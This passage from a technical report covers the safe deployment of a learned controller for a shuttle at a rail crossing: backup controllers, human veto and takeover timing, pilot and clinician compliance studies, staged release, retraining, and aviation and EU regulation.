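| Backup alone | 36% | 0 | 100% |

The overrides removed all recorded collisions with walls and victims but lowered the success rate from 43% to 30%. The simulator did not record fires as collisions in this test. The permanent switch raised the success rate to 40%, with the backup supplying about 65% of the commands. This rate did not differ significantly from that of either the learned policy alone or the backup alone. However, the combination found more victims on average than the backup alone and needed less than half the time per decision.

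A conventional planner that did not allow for accidental movements found every victim in 94% of runs, with 0.2 collisions per run. The wide, safe corridors of these maps may have helped it. On 500 larger maps with more difficult terrain, it completed 97% of runs, but only 50% without a collision. The cautious planner used as the backup completed 34% without a collision. A third planner, which allowed for accidental movements only where the ground seemed dangerous, completed 81% without a collision.

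Dimša and colleagues did not try this third planner as the backup for the learned policy. The backup gave most of the commands in the best combined version, so replacing it could well help more than training the policy further.

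## Letting a person overrule the controller

Zhong and colleagues' list of responses for a robot with no acceptable action left ends with calling a person. Operators can also involve people earlier. The three main arrangements differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The action does not happen | The person approves out of habit |
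| Watch and veto | The action goes ahead | The person stops watching or reacts too late |
| Take over on request | The backup controller has to act | The person starts without knowing the situation |

Approval suits slow, infrequent decisions, such as a drug dose every four hours. Nobody could approve all of the shuttle's 86,400 daily decisions, but a person could approve each "go" at a crossing it approaches 100 times a day. Each approval has to expire quickly. If a train has a 2% chance of arriving in each interval between readings, a "go" four intervals after the person last looked carries an extra risk of almost 8%.

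A veto requires a delay between the decision and the action. Once the shuttle starts, it cannot stop before the rails, so it would have to signal "go" and then wait long enough for a person to react. The person has to watch the whole time and needs some information that the controller does not have.

Takeover on request leaves the person free to do other things, but it relies on a monitor to detect the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because nothing prompted them. Commission errors are the main risk when a person approves the controller's actions, while takeover on request makes omission errors more likely.

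Under any of these arrangements, everyone has to know in advance whose decision prevails. The person also needs practice, because real emergencies are too rare to learn from.

### How early the request must come

At 5 m/s, the automatic switch to the backup controller has to happen 13.75 m before the rails. If a person has to brake instead and needs 4 seconds to respond, the shuttle travels another 20 m in that time, so the request to brake must come 33.75 m before the rails.

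Four seconds is a reasonable estimate of average takeover time, but it is a poor upper limit. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that hand control back to the driver, and defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking. One analysis in the review found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The times are also skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than the average.

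In one of the reviewed experiments, older drivers who had been reading averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, about half of them need more than 4 seconds and 5% need more than 7.8.

| Time to respond | Request before the rails |
|---|---|
| 0 s (automatic switch) | 13.75 m |
| 2.72 s (average across studies) | 27 m |
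| 4 s | 33.75 m |
| 7.8 s (slowest 5% of the older drivers) | 53 m |
| 19.79 s (slowest study average) | 113 m |

A remote operator also has to wait for the video to arrive, and each second of delay adds 5 m.

Asking much earlier also causes problems. The studies in the review recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. Results improve when drivers have more time than they need, but worsen when they have far too much, partly because they may take an early request for a false alarm. If the request comes at 53 m, many trains will have left the crossing before the shuttle gets there, so a large share of the requests would be unnecessary.

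Shorter times for taking over from automated driving are linked to harsher acceleration and less steady lane keeping, according to a meta-analysis of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis, summarised by the Greek road-safety observatory NRSO. Practice and a better signal are safer ways to shorten takeover times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, found shorter times among drivers who had already experienced a takeover, who were not holding a device, and who received a sound or vibration instead of only a visual request.

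Even with a generous allowance, the backup controller should brake at 13.75 m if nobody has responded. The person then helps most after the shuttle has stopped, for example by finding another route when a broken-down car blocks the crossing.

### What pilots do with a machine's advice

Pilots have been able to overrule a safety system for decades. TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. Pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves.

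*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 resolution advisories in radar data from busy European airspace. After 8 seconds, pilots were correctly following only 38% of the advisories that the study could assess. Under a second method, which allows 5 seconds for the pilot to react and a realistic rate of acceleration, this figure rose to 55%, and the share of responses in the wrong direction fell from 34% to 1%. Most of the apparent disobedience was therefore lateness, although 40% of responses were still too weak or absent.

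Waiting longer rarely helped when pilots had not reacted. Measured by the second method, 41 crews had not responded to a climb or descend advisory after 8 seconds and still had an active advisory at 12 seconds. None of them was following it correctly by then. A system that needs a person's response should treat no response by the deadline as a refusal and act on its own.

When pilots followed a descend advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically (five close encounters), compared with 250 feet when they did not respond (nine encounters). FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the organisation behind the study, could not draw statistically significant conclusions from these averages.

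The worst case of conflicting instructions happened on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. One member of the Tupolev crew pointed out that the TCAS instruction was "climb", but another answered that the controller was guiding them down, and both aircraft descended until they collided.

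The air traffic controller had less information than TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* explains that the Tupolev crew did not report their advisory. The Boeing crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision. In a statement attached to the investigation report, Switzerland cited a simulation in which the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories.

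The BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure is to follow the advisory without delay and then report it. Checking with the air traffic controller first could use up the time left for the manoeuvre. FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page from the Swiss civil aviation office, likewise states that pilots must obey at once, even against instructions from the ground.

People may not follow a rule under pressure, even when it is clear. SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011* describes an experienced crew who abandoned a climb advisory because an air traffic controller told them to descend. Their aircraft passed another with a separation of 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

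Training may be part of the explanation. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots had trained for some of the rarer and more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68% of test runs. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Airbus has a function in which the autopilot or flight guidance helps the crew fly the advisory. Automating a manoeuvre that has to start within seconds is more promising than asking people to react faster.

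### Alarm fatigue and over-reliance

People who hear frequent false alarms learn to ignore the real ones. Intensive-care devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and over 80% of alarms need no action, according to studies cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. In one study in the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a patient whose blood pressure dropped suddenly while the alarm was silenced. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped.

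These are mostly self-reports, so they are weak evidence of how often ignored alarms cause harm, but they support the earlier concern that operators would ignore a monitor with 86 false alarms a day.

Advice that is usually right causes the opposite problem, because people may accept it even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

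The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study. Feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was correct and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points. By the first two figures, advice that is right more than about 26% of the time improves average accuracy. But a human check is meant to catch the controller's errors, and in those cases the advice makes people less accurate.

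Where time allows, the person should record a decision before seeing the controller's. This keeps the two decisions independent and shows how often they differ.

### When a veto lowers safety

Suppose a person and a controller each choose between "go" and "wait" 10,000 times, and the person is wrong 100 times and the controller 20 times.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controller right | 9,885 | 95 |
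| Controller wrong | 15 | 5 |

They disagree 110 times, and the controller is right in 95 of those cases. If the person always prevails, the number of errors rises from 20 to 100. In general, overruling the controller changes the number of errors by

D × (2q − 1)

where D is the number of times the person overrules it and q is the share of those cases in which the controller was right. Overruling reduces errors only if q is below one half.

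A person who is less accurate than the controller can still help by overruling it selectively. Suppose the person overrules the controller only after a phone call to the signaller, does so 14 times, and is right 12 times. Errors fall from 20 to 10.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) measured how well doctors use a veto. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive-care doctors treated patients with sepsis and saw dose recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. In 228 trials, they stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for help from a senior colleague. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

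A third of the recommendations in this study were unsafe, so about 59% of the vetoes were justified. If only 1% had been unsafe and the doctors had behaved the same way, they would have made about 35 needless vetoes for each justified one. Real performance could well be worse, because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and people trust a system more when it is nearly always right.

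Needless vetoes matter less if they do little harm. If we apply the doctors' rates to the shuttle, where the penalty is 1 for a wait and 1000 for a collision, a veto over "go" is worthwhile when more than 0.035% of the shuttle's attempts to go are unsafe. After two independent "clear" readings, the risk is 0.034%, so the veto's benefit and harm are about equal. If the second reading is a stored copy of the first, the risk is 0.61% and the veto is clearly worthwhile, as long as the person is not looking at the same stored image.

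Letting a person order "go" when the controller has chosen "wait" is much riskier than the reverse. With the same penalties, that person has to be right more than 99.9% of the time to justify the override. Engineers should therefore let people stop the shuttle freely before it reaches the rails, but let them order it to go only after a separate check confirms that no train can come. Once the shuttle is on the rails, a "stop" command needs the same caution.

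People can also be too confident in what they see. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. According to WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026), the helicopter crew confirmed that they saw the jet but may have been looking at another aircraft. Investigators said one cause was relying too much on pilots to spot other aircraft. A person's confidence is a poor reason to let them overrule a controller with better sensors.

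### What to show the person

A person who can intervene needs to know what the controller believes, why it has chosen its action, and how long there is to respond. For a shuttle at 5 m/s, 33.75 m from the rails and with one "clear" reading, the display could show the following:

| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Belief | Chance of a train on the crossing: 6 in 1,000. Limit for going: 1 in 1,000 |
| Reason | Only one clear reading. Latest image: 0.2 seconds old |
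| Deadline | Automatic braking in 4 seconds unless you act |

The countdown should end at the last moment when a response can still make a difference. The shuttle would reach the rails in 6.75 seconds, but the person has only 4 seconds to respond, so the display should count down from 4. The age of the image matters because it lets the person notice a frozen camera, which they couldn't detect from the probability alone.

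The evidence that explanations help is weak. Festor and colleagues showed the doctors four kinds of explanation, including how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives. Eye tracking of 19 doctors showed that they glanced at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but paid no extra attention to the explanations or to the patient's monitor or chart. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. A reason on the display should therefore point to something the person can check quickly, such as a second camera.

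### What to log

Operators can find out whether a veto helps only if they record the cases of agreement as well as the interventions. For each request or override, the log should contain:

- the raw observations, the belief and the controller's proposed action
- what the display showed and when
- the person's response, its timing and any reason given
- the action that the system carried out
- what was really there, from a separate source such as trackside train records

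Michalski and Drozdowski's categories (following, weak, none, opposite and excessive) are a good way to classify responses. Their two methods gave very different results when applied to the same radar data, so operators should keep the original measurements as well as the categories. IATA, the airline association, planned to add indicators based on the second method to its data dashboard for airlines in 2025.

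The log should also show whether the safeguard was switched on. In two weeks of European airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 flights, or 0.6%, with TCAS in a mode that gives no avoidance instructions. They believe most of these crews had selected that mode by mistake.

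## Bringing the controller into service in stages

An operator can start this log before the controller has any control over the shuttle, then widen the controller's role in steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a detailed digital copy of the system, shadow running, a limited release and finally full release. In shadow running, the new controller receives live data and logs what it would do while the existing controller acts. *LC-Opt* (2025), on data-centre cooling, adds a trial on a physical test rig before shadow running and begins the release with non-critical equipment.

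The table adapts these steps to the shuttle, assuming that a human has driven it until now, and adds a stage in which the controller only advises the driver. The numbers are invented. A real operator should set its own numbers before each stage starts, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

| Stage | Who acts | Needed to move on | Forces a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | nobody on the real road | proofs complete; stress tests find no new type of failure | the shield allows an unsafe action |
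| Shadow running | the driver | 90 days with sensor errors in the specified range and every disagreement explained | an unsafe "go" that passes the shield |
| Advice only | the driver, who sees the controller's choice | drivers reject wrong advice in simulator drills | drivers accept wrong advice |
| Narrow release | the controller, in dry daylight, with trains held back and a driver on board | 10,000 crossings with overrides below 2% and a stuck rate below 1%; return to the old controller tested | a monitor alarm, or seven overrides in a day |
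| Wider release | the controller, with one new condition at a time | the same limits, counted separately for each condition | the same, or conditions outside the tested range |

How many stages the shuttle goes back depends on the cause. It returns to shadow running if a sensor has become less accurate, and to the simulator if a new type of failure has appeared.

### Shadow running

At 100 approaches to the crossing a day, the shuttle would take 82 years to complete the 3 million failure-free crossings needed to support its risk limit. Shadow running is therefore too slow for measuring the collision rate, though it works well for testing the assumptions behind the other safeguards.

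In 90 days, the shuttle makes 9,000 approaches and meets a train on about 900 of them. If its readings are independent, the first two readings on an approach will both be falsely "clear" about twice in that period. If the camera repeats its previous image 10% of the time, this will happen six or seven times. An operator who investigates after six such cases would catch the fault in about 63% of 90-day trials, and would raise a false alarm in about 3% of trials without the fault. Comparing successive images in the log would reveal the repeats on the first day.

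The log soon stops being useful for evaluating a policy once the policy disagrees with the driver. If the policy chooses "go" after the second reading and the driver waits for three more, trackside records show whether a train was there, but not whether the shuttle would have cleared the rails in time, because it didn't set off then.

Disagreement with the existing controller is also less informative when that controller is poor. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) re-examined three influential learned controllers for managing computer services. One advantage shrank about fortyfold when the comparison used a production-quality controller. Operators should compare the policy with the controller they actually use, at its current settings.

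### Advice and narrow release

During the advice stage, drivers still make the decision, but they may follow wrong advice, as the radiologists did. The shield should therefore check the advice from this stage onward, and on some approaches drivers should record their own choice before seeing it.

When an action cannot be undone, a limited release has to make errors less harmful as well as less frequent. Letting the controller decide at only one crossing in ten makes collisions rarer but just as deadly, whereas holding trains back with signals makes a wrong "go" survivable. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets similar conditions for flight tests of a neural network. The aircraft flies only in clear weather and stays between a minimum and a maximum altitude, which rules out hitting the ground. Engineers simulate every scenario first,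 and a human pilot flies the aircraft to and from the test range.

The trigger of seven overrides in a day is based on the 2% limit. At 100 approaches a day and a true override rate of 2%, seven or more overrides occur by chance about once in eight months. If the rate rises to 6%, the trigger fires on 39% of days, so the operator usually learns of the change within a few days. For collision risk, a single unsafe "go" that passes the shield is enough to fire a trigger.

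The operator must also be able to switch back to the old controller quickly. Engineers should rehearse the switch and allow it only while the shuttle is parked or stopped before the rails.

### Controllers that have left the simulator

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. In systems that reach production, the learned part usually handles a narrow task inside an existing controller. For example, when BCOOLER, DeepMind's controller for cooling equipment, has no safe action, it returns control to the existing system.

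| Controller | Actions | Main safeguard | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon balloons | up or down (discrete) | safety layer around the network | normal operation |
| Speed limits on Interstate 24 | 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph (discrete) | mask and three correction rules | normal operation |
| InnoCube satellite | wheel torques (continuous) | hard limits and automatic shutdown | repeated tests in orbit |
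| X-62A aircraft | flight commands (continuous) | safety trips and pilots on board | supervised test flights |
| Power-grid switching | changes to grid connections (discrete) | simulating actions before use | simulation |

Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere, which steered by changing altitude to catch different winds. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) is the company's account of how it introduced a learned controller. After tens of millions of simulated flight hours, Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller over Peru in July 2019, near a balloon with the conventional one. The balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to its target. Loon then ran a 39-day trial over the Pacific, at a site where the conventional controller was known to do very well. Over nearly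 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller stayed in range more often and used less power. Loon then moved it into normal operation, and the project ended in 2021. Loon's experience is strong evidence that a learned policy can work outside the simulator, but weak evidence about irreversible errors, because a balloon that drifts out of range can usually drift back.

The closest case to the shuttle is on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where Zhang, Zhang and colleagues put 67 overhead speed-limit signs under learned control on 8 March 2024 (*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, 2025). The policy ran in shadow mode from January until the launch. Every 30 seconds, it sets each sign to one of five speed limits based on local speed and traffic density. A mask prevents any sign from showing a limit more than 10 mph above that of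 the next sign down the road. Three further rules keep the limit close to actual traffic speed, cap it at the legal maximum, and remove brief rises between two lower limits.

In the first six months, the system made about 34 million decisions. At signs with the usual 70 mph maximum, the policy's choice took effect unchanged about 98% of the time. In the eastbound peak hours, it did so only 86.5% of the time. The policy needed the most correction in those hours, which the overall average does not show.

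The researchers also ran the older rule-based algorithm in shadow mode so they could compare the two after the launch. The learned controller warned drivers of slow traffic correctly in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the old one, with false warnings at about 1.6% for both. When the researchers judged the learned controller by the same roadside radar that it used as input, its score rose to 98.0%. The 88.6% figure, which came from a separate camera network, is more accurate, and this is a good reason to check a controller against sensors that it does not use.

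The evidence on crashes is weaker. Monthly crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 at times when the signs showed a reduced limit or, before the system existed, would have shown one. Other crashes rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month, so the total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The 26% reduction in the paper's summary appears to add the 14% fall to the 12% rise. These figures also combine periods under the old and new algorithms, so they can't show what the learned policy contributed.

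*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a learned controller that turns a 4.2 kg satellite by changing the speed of its internal wheels. The first test in orbit, on 30 October 2025, used low limits on wheel speed and torque, which the operators later relaxed. Unsupervised experiments could last at most 15 minutes. A separate module, the Safety Cage, shuts the controller off if the satellite exceeds a limit such as 20 degrees of rotation per second, and only an operator can restart the experiment. Shutting the controller off is safe here because the satellite still collects enough power while tumbling.

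In a series of seven manoeuvres, the learned controller settled within 1 degree of its target every time. It took 44 to 96 seconds, compared with 14 to 38 in simulation, partly because the real wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds. The satellite's existing controller reached the same accuracy in three of seven manoeuvres, but its designers had not tuned it for high accuracy.

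The X-62A is an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the test team started with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to mock dogfights, in which the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights. Neither account specifies that the AI was trained with reinforcement learning, so the flights are more useful as evidence about safeguards than about the training method.

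*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such safeguard, a filter that gradually mixes a backup manoeuvre into the pilot's command as the aircraft nears a limit. It kept the X-62A within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed those limits. The method needs continuous commands, so a shuttle can't use it to choose between "go" and "wait".

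Reinforcement-learning controllers for power-grid switching appear not to have been used outside simulation. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a competition on simulated grids as a major benchmark driving the field. Successful entries typically shorten the list of actions in advance and simulate or search through options before acting. A grid operator could run such a controller in shadow mode, where its choices would not affect the grid.

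### What survives retraining

A retrained policy is a new controller, even if its code and purpose are the same. Some of the evidence for the old controller depends on its network's weights, while other evidence concerns the sensors, the shield or the operating environment.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Forbidden actions and risk limits | valid |
| Shield or backup argument | valid if it assumes nothing about the policy |
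| Sensor error rates for each true state | valid while the sensor and operating conditions stay the same |
| Proofs about the network | void; engineers must repeat them |
| Failure-free crossings | void; the count starts again |
| Override, stuck and disagreement rates | void |
| Alarm thresholds based on the policy's runs or scores | void; engineers must recalibrate them |
| Recorded observations | reusable as input to the new policy |

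If the operator retrains the shuttle every month, each version makes only about 3,000 approaches. Even if none of them ends in a collision, 3,000 approaches support only an upper limit of 0.1% on the collision risk per approach, which is a thousand times too high. Service experience with a frequently updated policy therefore never provides strong statistical evidence, and the safety argument has to rest on the shield and the backup controller.

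Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should not replace all confidence in the learned controller. The X-62A team used this kind of protection while retraining the AI daily and flying it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* credits the aircraft's safety trip system with making such fast updates possible.

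Djebko and colleagues retrained their policy because the operators had tightened the rotation limit. The old policy had been trained without such a limit, so it could exceed the new one on large turns, and the Safety Cage would then have shut the controller off. Retraining made the controller more likely to finish its manoeuvres, but the Safety Cage provided the protection against fast rotation both before and after retraining.

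A new version should repeat all the stages, though it can pass through some of them faster. On Interstate 24, each new version runs for about a month on live data without controlling traffic, then has to pass acceptance tests with the highway authority. The team had made 16 releases this way by December 2024.

### What assessors ask for

Aviation has the most detailed requirements, but its requirements for reinforcement learning are unfinished. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion failure-free hours to support by testing. Conventional software standards call for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but a trained network has no such code.

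EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has therefore extended the usual development process with steps for training and verifying a model. According to Christensen and colleagues, it expects applicants to set measurable limits on how much worse the model may do on new data, verify the model against a formal specification, and provide evidence that it behaves stably in all specified operating conditions, including rare ones. They report that some machine-learning systems have met conventional requirements up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality, but higher levels need additional methods.

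| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | runtime assurance for aircraft with complex functions | published; revised in 2021 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | assistance to people and cooperation with them | published March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 3 | adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation | proposed |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | proposed; reinforcement learning to follow |
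| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | development of aircraft systems with machine learning | forthcoming as of August 2026 |

EASA distinguishes systems that act under human oversight (Level 2) from those that may act with little or no human intervention (Level 3). A shuttle that chooses "go" by itself would be Level 3. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA's detailed specifications so far cover only Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised learning.

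*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing their joint standard, originally numbered AS6983. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming in August 2026. EUROCAE also plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, targeted for 30 June 2027. Until then, using a conventional backup controller with runtime assurance is the easier route to approval, because most of the safety argument would concern parts that assessors already know how to check.

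The EU AI Act applies more widely. Its duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force has postponed these duties. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the two new dates:

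- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, which include safety components for road traffic and electricity supply.
- 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

Aircraft are a special case, since the high-risk requirements reach them through aviation rules. EASA wrote its proposed specifications in response to those requirements.

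### A safety case for the crossing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each of them. Christensen and colleagues describe a safety case for an aircraft collision-avoidance controller that combines a network with a lookup table. Their safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation, which links claims to evidence in a diagram.

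For the shuttle, the main claim is that it causes at most one collision per million crossings in the specified conditions. It goes only when the shield allows it. The shield requires the camera readings, taken together, to be at least 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, times as likely with a clear crossing as with an occupied one, which takes at least five "clear" readings. A trackside detector must also report no train. Signals hold back approaching trains from the first reading until the shuttle has crossed. Once the shuttle has started, a separate controller drives it off the rails. The case then gives each possible cause of a collision a share of the permitted risk:

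| Cause of a collision | Risk per million crossings | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate false "clear" readings | 0.05 | sensor tests with and without a train |
| A shared camera fault, missed by the checks and the detector | 0.3 | 1,000 test approaches; detector records |
| A train passes its stop signal | 0.3 | railway records |
| The shuttle stops on the rails and a train comes | 0.2 | tests of the drive and the separate controller |
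| "Go" bypasses the shield | 0.1 | code review and deliberate fault tests |
| Total | 0.95 | |

The first figure assumes that 10% of approaches meet a train, and that readings are independent apart from the shared faults in the second row. The second is the product of the same 10%, a 0.3% chance of an undetected shared fault, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the detector misses the train. A thousand test approaches without such a fault support the 0.3% at 95% confidence. Without the detector, the engineers would have to show that undetected shared faults occur on at most 3 in a million approaches, which would take a million test approaches. Adding a second kind of sensor is therefore more useful than testing the camera further.

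The assumption that the controller meets a train on 10% of its approaches depends on the policy's arrival times, so retraining could invalidate the safety case even though the policy doesn't appear in the table. If a faster policy met a train on half of its approaches, the first two risks would be five times as high, and the total would rise to about 2.4 per million.

The engineers can remove this dependence by assuming a train is there on every approach. Suppose the shield then requires 18⁶ instead of 18⁵, which takes at least six "clear" readings, and the detector misses only 1 train in 10,000. The total is then 0.93. The shuttle waits at least one reading longer at each crossing, but a new policy's arrival times no longer affect the argument.
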